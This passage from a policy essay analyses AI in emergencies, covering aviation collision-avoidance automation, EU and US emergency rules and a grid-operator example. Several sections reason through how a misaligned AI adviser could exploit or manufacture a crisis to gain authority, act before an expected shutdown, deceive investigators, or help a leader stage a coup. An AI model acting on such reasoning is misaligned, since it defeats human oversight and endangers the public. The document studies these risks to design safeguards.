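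Both kinds of safeguard in the water example were present in 1964, but neither worked. Herrick had independent information but no power to delay the strikes. Congress had to agree to the wider use of force, but it relied on the administration's account of the attack. The administration had drafted a similar resolution months earlier, so it was ready to act on a false report. An AI adviser could probably encourage a leader's existing plan much more easily than it could persuade a reluctant leader to adopt a new one.

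### Leaders who use AI to seize power

A person could also use AI and a crisis to take power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this risk. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, but AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove that need. The report identifies three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with loyalties that their makers have hidden, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful AI. All three depend on AI far more advanced than today's.

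In one of the report's scenarios, a military hurries to replace soldiers with robots as tensions with a rival country rise. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. In some situations, the robots would carry out an illegal order that could enable a coup.

In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, saying it was necessary to protect the country from "anti-state forces". Parliament voted to lift it within hours. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that several military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented a worse outcome. Replacing those commanders with machines that obeyed the president's every order would have removed that protection.

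Remedies for AI misconduct can conflict with remedies for human misconduct. Making an AI system follow its operator's instructions would make it less likely to exploit or manufacture a crisis, but more useful to an operator planning a coup. Requiring a second official's approval helps in both cases, provided the leader cannot appoint an ally to that role. The two dangers can also occur together. Forethought suggests that a leader might seize power with the help of secretly misaligned AI systems, then lose it to them.

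### Would a crisis help a misaligned system?

Crises attract scrutiny, as the attack on Hugging Face did, and this should discourage a system with something to hide. But where investigators look depends on what they think caused the problem. In the water example, they would probably look first for foreign attackers and might even use the adviser to help. Scrutiny also tends to come later, so it protects people only if they can still take back the authority when they discover the deception.

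A crisis is also hard to control. In Payne's simulations, opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, and models often misjudged what a rival would do as a deadline approached. A system that started a war to gain authority could easily end up with less. This is a strong objection to causing a major crisis, but a weaker one to exaggerating a minor threat, where the system has to predict only how a few officials will react. Opportunism doesn't require this control, since the system can wait for a crisis someone else has started.

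To pursue its goals, an AI system would need electricity, data centers and people to maintain them. A nuclear war or a long power failure could destroy these, so a system that understood this would have good reason to avoid such crises. That reason would not apply to the many emergencies that would leave the equipment running, such as a financial panic, an epidemic or a false report of an attack.

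The best reason to doubt that a capable AI system would exploit or cause an emergency is that it might gain more in normal conditions. Organizations are already giving AI more work, as the US military did with Maven before the war with Iran. A system that performed well could receive much of the authority it wanted without taking any risk. In the earlier calculation, raising the value of continued good behavior from 10 to 20 was enough to make exploiting the crisis not worthwhile.

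Waiting is also risky for a misaligned system, because developers may retrain or replace it or find better ways to detect misalignment. If it expected to be shut down next month, it would gain much less by continuing to behave well, and it might take a chance that a system expecting to keep running would refuse. A system with poor judgment might also act when waiting would have served its goals better. The first serious attempt to exploit an emergency could therefore come from a system that is not capable enough to succeed, which would warn people if they recognized it as an attempt and not an error.

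## Collision avoidance in aircraft and the case that automation preserves control

A machine can sometimes do what people want when they are too busy, too slow or even unconscious. Taking a decision away from an overloaded person may then bring the outcome closer to what that person intended. Aviation offers good evidence for this, because two kinds of automatic system intervene when a crash is seconds away.

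This benefit is different from human oversight. A pilot who has blacked out cannot refuse or stop anything, but a system that keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground still serves the pilot's purpose.

### One controller and two instructions

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on board. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, one air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft while also guiding a delayed Airbus on a second screen and a different radio frequency. His colleague had gone to rest, which managers had allowed on quiet nights for years.

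Maintenance work had disabled the visual alert on his radar screens. It would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, in time to separate the aircraft with a simple instruction. He did not know the alert was off, so, like the staff who expected Maven to flag outdated records, he could not tell whether the lack of a warning meant there was no problem. Controllers in Karlsruhe received an alert and tried 11 times to phone him, but Zurich's direct lines were off until less than a minute before the collision.

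Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of ground equipment. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, uses their replies to track their position and altitude, and calculates when they will be closest. At high altitude, it warns the crew of traffic when that moment is 48 seconds away. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft are likely to pass too close, it issues a "resolution advisory", usually an instruction to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate by radio, so if one crew gets an instruction to climb, the other gets one to descend.

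Suppose two aircraft start at the same height and each changes altitude by 1,500 feet per minute, the normal rate for an advisory. If one climbs and the other descends, they will be 1,250 feet apart vertically after 25 seconds. If both descend, they will still be at the same height, as the two aircraft were when they collided at Überlingen.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
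| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

The Tupolev crew was already starting to descend when TCAS issued an advisory to climb. The copilot pointed out the advisory, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing crew followed its own advisory and descended too.

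### Why pilots must now follow TCAS

Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had accurately followed their first TCAS advisories. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed at its original height while the Tupolev descended. Instead, the Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller.

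There were good reasons to give TCAS priority. The controller's radar picture updated every 12 seconds, while TCAS recalculated every second. The controller mistakenly told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. He also could not see the advisories TCAS had issued to either crew. TCAS issues an advisory only when the usual ways of keeping aircraft apart may have failed, so stopping to consult the controller would use up the time left to avoid a collision.

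The rules before the accident were contradictory. In 1997, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, had recommended training pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller, and it reminded governments of this in August 2002. But the Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* adds that the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, while also telling pilots to obey TCAS advisories. A similar conflict had led to a near miss in Japan in January 2001, when a sudden maneuver to avoid the other aircraft seriously injured nine people.

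ICAO strengthened its rules in March 2003, effective that November. The current British version, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports following an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. The controller is again responsible for keeping the aircraft apart once the crew reports returning to the assigned course. Regulators therefore agreed, before any particular emergency began, to give the machine priority over one person, the controller, for a short time.

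Engineers also improved how TCAS responds when a pilot disobeys an advisory. EUROCONTROL found that a modification developed before the accident would have reversed the original advisories when the Tupolev kept descending. If the Boeing crew had obeyed the new instruction, the aircraft would have missed each other. A 2008 update allowed more reversals of this kind.

Even so, pilots do not always follow advisories. The danger here is too little reliance on the machine, the opposite of automation bias. Shieff (2020), in *TCAS Trouble*, reports EUROCONTROL's initial finding that, over 12 months in central Europe, pilots flew only 38% of advisories correctly and moved in the wrong direction in 34%. EUROCONTROL later corrected some of its results, but Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, still found that pilots often flew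 advisories incorrectly. In a separate survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and an airline association, pilots had not followed 15% of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. Radar can record errors that pilots do not notice or report, which may partly explain why the survey figure is lower.

### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) goes further than TCAS by flying the aircraft itself. The Air Force started fitting it to F-16 fighters in September 2014. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

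The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for Air Force fighter units, says the software should activate only when necessary to prevent a crash. It therefore waits until the pilot has almost no time left to react, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the software returns control to the pilot. Defence Blog notes that pilots can override the system, which they do by holding down a switch on the control stick. Waiting until the last moment leaves pilots free to fly low on purpose and gives them less reason to switch the system off.

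In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness under strong acceleration. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft. He could not use the override while unconscious, so the system had complete control for those few seconds. But few pilots would want a system to wait for their approval in that state.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest published count, crediting the system with 12 rescues that saved 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, probably because it predates the latest rescue. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Both organizations helped develop the system. Some of the pilots might have recovered unaided, but unconscious pilots could not have.

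### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve many more missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles.

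Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war. He later said he had been far from certain that it was false. But he judged correctly, and obeying the machine as quickly as a pilot should obey TCAS would have been a serious mistake.

| | TCAS | Auto GCAS | Soviet missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep two aircraft apart | Keep an undamaged aircraft from hitting the ground | Detect an attack without starting a war by mistake |
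| Test record | Simulations, trials and years of airline use | Test flights, then use in F-16s since 2014 | New system, with no real attack to test it on |
| Can people undo a mistaken response? | Usually, by returning to the assigned height | Usually, by resuming the flight | No, if leaders launch missiles |
| Independent evidence | The controller's radar and the crew's eyesight | The pilot's view and instruments | Ground radar, after a delay |

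Independent evidence matters most when someone has time to use it. Petrov had minutes, while an F-16 pilot may have a second or two. The controller's radar may also be less independent of TCAS than it seems, because both rely on the altitude that an aircraft's own equipment reports.

A simple automatic rule could have helped in 1983 too, by requiring confirmation from ground radar before the center reported an attack. But it could also delay a genuine warning. Petrov's doubt about the size of the attack would have been harder to automate, because it depended on a judgment about what an enemy would plausibly do.

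### Could AI help leaders in a crisis?

AI might similarly help a leader who has too many reports to read. It could sort the reports, check claims against other sources and suggest options, but the evidence differs for each task.

Suppose an emergency center receives 600 reports an hour, of which 20 are important, and its staff can read 40. If they choose at random, they will find one or two of the important ones. If an AI filter picks out 30 reports, including 18 of the important ones, staff can read all 30 and still have time for 10 of the rejected reports. Those 10 would rarely include one of the two missed reports in any given hour, but over a day staff would expect to find about one. If the filter got worse and missed 10 important reports an hour, they would find about four a day. Sampling the rejected reports can therefore reveal that the filter is failing, even though it won't find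 every missed report.

Evidence from 2026 supports using AI for parts of this work. Hugging Face's AI agents analyzed the record of the July attack in hours instead of days, and Palantir's new checking feature reportedly found some anomalies in targeting data. In laboratory studies, accurate advice improved people's answers under time pressure. But these examples involved analysts and volunteers, not national leaders, and the false intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship came from an AI model. A model should therefore check a claim against original records, because a second model asked to judge the first one's summary may repeat the mistake.

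AI is probably more useful for finding options than for choosing one. When researchers asked models each question about nuclear escalation five times, most questions received more than one answer. That makes a single recommendation unreliable, but an official could investigate the different answers as possibilities.

Officials quoted in Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026) mostly favored this limited role. Saif Al Dhaheri, who runs the UAE's National Operations Center, said its teams often had only 90 seconds to respond to missiles and drones. He wanted software to filter risks and handle routine disruptions, such as power failures, while people made decisions with serious consequences. Ben Kite, a retired British general who led defense intelligence, said crises usually go wrong because people misinterpret information, not because they lack it. He thought AI could help people interpret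 information and could also monitor leaders for fatigue and stress.

Oleksandr Balanutsa, Ukraine's ambassador to the UAE and a former deputy defense minister, also wanted people to decide. He said Ukraine had learned from hard experience that AI must be in place before a crisis, because there is no time to test it during one. The panel also heard that operators had delayed an interception because civilians were below, which a machine programmed only to destroy incoming missiles might not have done.

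These are experienced people's opinions, not measurements of how well their systems work. A 90-second limit also makes the line between filtering and deciding less clear than they suggest. If software removes a missile from the display, nobody will have time to find it in the raw data, so the person officially responsible for the decision never gets the chance to make it.

### When faster work leaves no spare time

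Organizations may use the time that AI saves to do more, leaving people as rushed as before. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column published in The Straits Times, makes this objection about both warfare and office work. It cites an eight-month study of a US technology company, in which AI raised productivity but brought fatigue, burnout and weaker decision-making.

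In the earlier example, AI that prepared the files let six reviewers clear 90 cases an hour instead of 36. If managers kept sending them 36, the reviewers would have 6 minutes per case left to check other sources. At 90 cases an hour, they would lose that time and be no better able to find an error in the files.

Aviation has rules against using up a safety margin in this way. Under an ICAO standard quoted by BFU, collision avoidance equipment on aircraft must not be a factor in deciding whether an area needs air traffic services. FAA cites a similar principle for future air traffic systems, under which planners may not count collision avoidance toward the safety level required for keeping aircraft apart. An emergency center could likewise limit how many cases each reviewer receives, even after AI makes the work faster. In a war, however, a commander may fear that an enemy without such limits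 will act first.

Balanutsa said that the person who presses the button is responsible if a system recommends the wrong decision. The column warns that this may be unfair, citing the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. The Zurich controller made mistakes, but managers had let him work alone and nobody had told him his visual alert was off, and punishing him would not have corrected either problem.

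### When automation adds to control

Automation is most likely to add to human control when people agree on the goal beforehand and have tested the system in realistic conditions. Its authority should cover a specific danger and end when that danger has passed. People need to know when the system isn't working and which instruction to follow if the system's conflicts with a person's. When there is time, they should have evidence from outside the system and the power to act on it. When there isn't, the system should act without them only if waiting would be more dangerous than a mistaken intervention, as it is for an F-16 about to hit the ground.

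An AI system that sorts reports could meet these conditions if staff regularly checked the reports it rejected and managers did not fill the time it saved with more cases. The conditions would be much harder to meet for a system that decided whether to evacuate a city or respond to a missile attack, because leaders might disagree about the goal, realistic tests would be rare, and people might be unable to undo its decision.

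## Rules for emergency use written in advance

Aviation regulators decided in advance that pilots should follow a collision warning even if a controller disagrees. European law and US military policy also contain rules for using AI in an emergency, but these mostly specify which reviews an organization may postpone or skip. They do much less to limit what the AI may do once it is running.

### Using an unassessed system in the European Union

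The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes some AI systems as high-risk, including safety components in electricity and water supply. Before selling such a system, a company must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most high-risk uses, including electricity supply, the company does this assessment itself.

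Article 46 of the Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, lets a market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on sale) authorize a particular system before its assessment is complete. The authority must have exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health or key infrastructure. The authorization lasts for a limited period, but the article does not specify how long.

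Under the provision described in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 130*, police and civil protection authorities may start using an AI system in a justified emergency before it is authorized. They must request authorization during or after its use, and if the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. Discarding the results works if the system produced a list of suspects, but it cannot reverse a power cut that the system caused.

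Under Article 46, the regulator may authorize a system only after concluding that it meets the Act's requirements. The article therefore does not openly set a lower standard, as the FDA's emergency authorizations do. But the regulator must reach this conclusion before the assessment that should support it is finished, perhaps within hours.

### Live biometric identification

Article 5 bans most police use of live biometric identification in public places, such as software that compares faces on street cameras with a watch list. The exceptions include searching for a missing person, preventing an imminent threat to life and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. Each country must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions.

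Police normally need approval in advance from a court or an independent administrative authority, according to the text reproduced by Prighter, a compliance company. The online guide *Prohibited AI Practices* explains that in an urgent case they may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. This deadline applies only to the request, so if police asked after 24 hours and the court refused three days later, the software could have been running for four days.

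Police must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, according to RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*. In an urgent case, they can start using the system before registering it, but they must still complete the rights assessment first.

### An exception to duties that have not begun

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as policing and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The biometric rules in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025.

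The regulation did not postpone Article 46, so the exception is already in force. But it has almost no practical effect until December 2027, because companies do not have to meet the high-risk requirements before then.

Systems already in use before these dates need to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private grid company that installs an AI system during a crisis in 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without an assessment or an emergency authorization. This exemption also covers later units of the same model, as long as its design stays the same.

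The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that about a year after the Article 5 bans took effect, no regulator had announced any action to enforce them. Organizations may have been complying, or regulators may not have been checking, since many national authorities share responsibility for enforcement.

### The Pentagon's waiver

eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the AI Act does not apply to military or national security uses. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

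Under the 2023 version, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. They consider whether operators can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and whether realistic tests support the design. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review, but not the legal review.

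| Rule | Who decides | Can use begin before approval? | Deadline | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 46, ordinary route | National market surveillance authority | No | Complete the assessment without undue delay | The system must pass its assessment first |
| Article 46, police and civil protection | National market surveillance authority | Yes | Request approval without undue delay | Stop at once and discard the results |
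| Article 5, live biometric identification | Court or independent authority | Yes, if urgent | Request approval within 24 hours | Stop at once and delete the data and results |
| Directive 3000.09 waiver | Deputy secretary of defense | No | None for the skipped review | The senior review goes ahead |

The directive would have had little effect on the military cases described earlier. It exempts from senior review many operator-supervised defenses that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attack, probably including Patriot in automatic mode. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each strike, so it does not need senior review either. In a crisis, a commander could rely much more heavily on either system without requesting a waiver.

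The Pentagon can also change the directive without a vote in Congress. Under a law passed in December 2023, it must notify Congress of any change within 30 days.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement made no exception for emergencies, but it was not a treaty and did not provide for inspections or define "control".

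It also covered only the decision to use the weapons, not the warnings and advice that inform that decision. An AI system could mislead a president who fully controlled the launch, much as the false satellite alarm of 1983 could have misled Soviet leaders.

### Preparing for an AI emergency

Other proposals concern emergencies that AI itself causes. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control over AI should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, adopted after the attack on Hugging Face, is the kind of threshold the report found missing, but it covers only one company.

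A threshold is hard to write without an agreed definition of loss of control. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that some definitions include recoverable events, while others apply only when there is no clear path to regaining control. An emergency law based on the first kind might apply to minor faults, while one based on the second might take effect too late.

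Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that governments should draft agreements and emergency powers before a crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. A US-led draft had been ready for years, so countries could agree quickly once they had the political will. But the amendment was not an emergency measure, and having a draft ready did not bring about that political will any sooner.

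Chatham House wants each country to have emergency powers that take effect automatically when preset conditions are met. Officials could then demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their operations, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency requirements.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes reserving automatic responses for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow. These responses would work like trading halts and be easy to reset. If a system deliberately resisted control, officials would authorize increasingly severe steps, up to shutting down power infrastructure. They would therefore need to know which kind of incident they faced, a problem the paper mostly does not address. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators who could read the agents' reasoning still disagreed with the company about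 the main motive.

### Faster action or tighter limits

In October 2026 the Cato Institute proposed limits on the emergency powers that US state governors could use against AI. A governor's declaration would require objective, verifiable findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company involved. It would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. An approved declaration would still expire on a fixed date, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would also list which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the broadest ones, such as taking private property or suspending unrelated laws.

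Cato and Chatham House both want the conditions for emergency powers defined in advance. Chatham House wants those conditions to trigger the government's response, while Cato wants them to prevent a governor from acting without good evidence.

Cato replies that its reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a real crisis. This is convincing for the legislative vote, which comes later, but less convincing for the independent findings. Chatham House notes that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. A company's warning might be the only evidence available on the first day, but Cato says such a warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny.

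The proposals also conflict over how broad the powers should be. Gruetzemacher's stronger measures include denying an AI system computing power and shutting down networks. A governor might need the power to take control of private property to order either one.

A law could reduce the conflict by requiring stronger evidence for stronger measures. For example, a company's warning might justify disconnecting one of its data centers for 24 hours. A longer or wider shutdown would need independent findings, and one lasting more than 14 days would need a vote. The first order could still be a harmful mistake, and a very fast incident might need a wider shutdown on the first day.

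### A grid operator's 72-hour decision

In an invented example, an ice storm has damaged power lines, and a regional grid operator must cut power to neighborhoods in turn. An AI system recommends which circuits to switch, and a person approves each change. The system recommends 60 changes an hour, but each takes three minutes to check, so the two people on duty can check only 40. The system's supplier asks the operator to let it switch circuits without approval for 72 hours.

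The European rules would not settle the request. From December 2027, a new system of this kind would probably be classed as high-risk because its failure could endanger people. The supplier could not avoid this by calling it a tool for optimizing performance, because the European Union's revised definition of a safety component covers systems whose failure is dangerous. Under Article 46, a private operator would need the regulator's permission to use the system before it had completed its assessment. The article would not apply once the system had been assessed, and it does not address removing a person's approval. The Act's general requirement for human oversight would still apply, but the operator would have to work out the details.

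| Term | What the operator writes down | How it could fail under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Listed residential circuits only, with no more than 100 megawatts off at once | Staff add circuits during the night because the list is too short |
| Expiry | Permission ends automatically after 72 hours, with one renewal at most | Managers renew it because nothing has gone wrong |
| Logging | A separate computer records every action and the data behind it | Nobody has time to read the records |
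| Revocation | The shift supervisor can end the permission without asking anyone | The supervisor hesitates because there are too few people to take over |
| Manual fallback | The crew practices switching by hand from a printed schedule | Managers cancel the practice to save time |

**Scope.** Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires. Here, the operator bars the system from cutting power to hospitals and waterworks and lets it switch off at most 20 megawatts in any five minutes. If the supervisor takes 15 minutes to notice a fault and stop the system, it can wrongly switch off at most 60 megawatts, or 3% of demand in a region that uses 2,000. Separate equipment that the AI cannot alter should enforce these limits. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions, but tired staff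 could make the same mistake without being manipulated.

Each renewal of a 72-hour emergency authorization may look reasonable because the system has worked so far and the storm damage remains. If every renewal had a 90% chance of approval, the chance of nine in a row would be 39%, and the authorization would then last 30 days. A limit of one renewal keeps the total to six days. The decision to renew should rest on weather reports and staffing, not only on the system's account of its own performance. The deadline should also fall when a full crew is on duty, because an abrupt return to manual work at 3 a.m. could cause a failure.

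Even Cato's 14-day limit would be too long to prevent routine renewal here. If a governor's emergency order granted the permission, the governor could renew it four times before the legislature had to vote.

**Logging.** Over 72 hours, the system would make 4,320 changes. Checking a random one in 20 of them, at five minutes each, would take an engineer 18 hours. If 1% of the changes were wrong, the sample would contain about two of the wrong ones. A sample this size is enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones, so the engineer should also check every change that triggers a complaint or an alarm.

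To take back control, the supervisor needs a switch that stops the AI and a view of the grid that does not come from the AI. Gaube and colleagues note that a safe handover depends on awareness of the current situation. Here, that means knowing which circuits are already off and for how long.

The manual fallback can be slower than the AI system. The operator would need three people checking continuously to match the system's 60 changes an hour, but if the crew switched larger groups of homes and made only 20 changes an hour, one person could check them all. Some homes would lose power for longer, but the supervisor could stop the AI system without waiting for more staff. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders are more likely to order a national shutdown if the country can cope with the consequences.

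### Which safeguards have been tested

Automatic limits have the strongest record. Trading halts worked as designed in March 2020, though a fall in share prices is much easier to measure than misconduct by an AI system. Expiry dates have a mixed record, since the French antiterrorism powers stayed in force past their expiry dates. Keeping people available to take over helped Facebook restore human review, but its moderators, unlike a grid crew, did not have to resume work within minutes.

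Rehearsals can help or harm, depending on what people practice. The Patriot crews' rote drills were a mistake. To avoid repeating it, a grid operator should include wrong recommendations in its drills and require the crew to find them.

Article 46 will not get a serious test before December 2027. Chatham House's automatic emergency powers, Gruetzemacher's escalating responses and Cato's limits for AI emergencies are still proposals. Pennsylvania's 21-day limit on emergency declarations resembles Cato's time limit, but it does not show whether an independent body could confirm an AI incident quickly enough.

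A grid operator can test its rules for emergency use in mild weather. It could let the AI system control a few circuits for an hour, then revoke the permission without warning the crew and measure how long they take to regain control.
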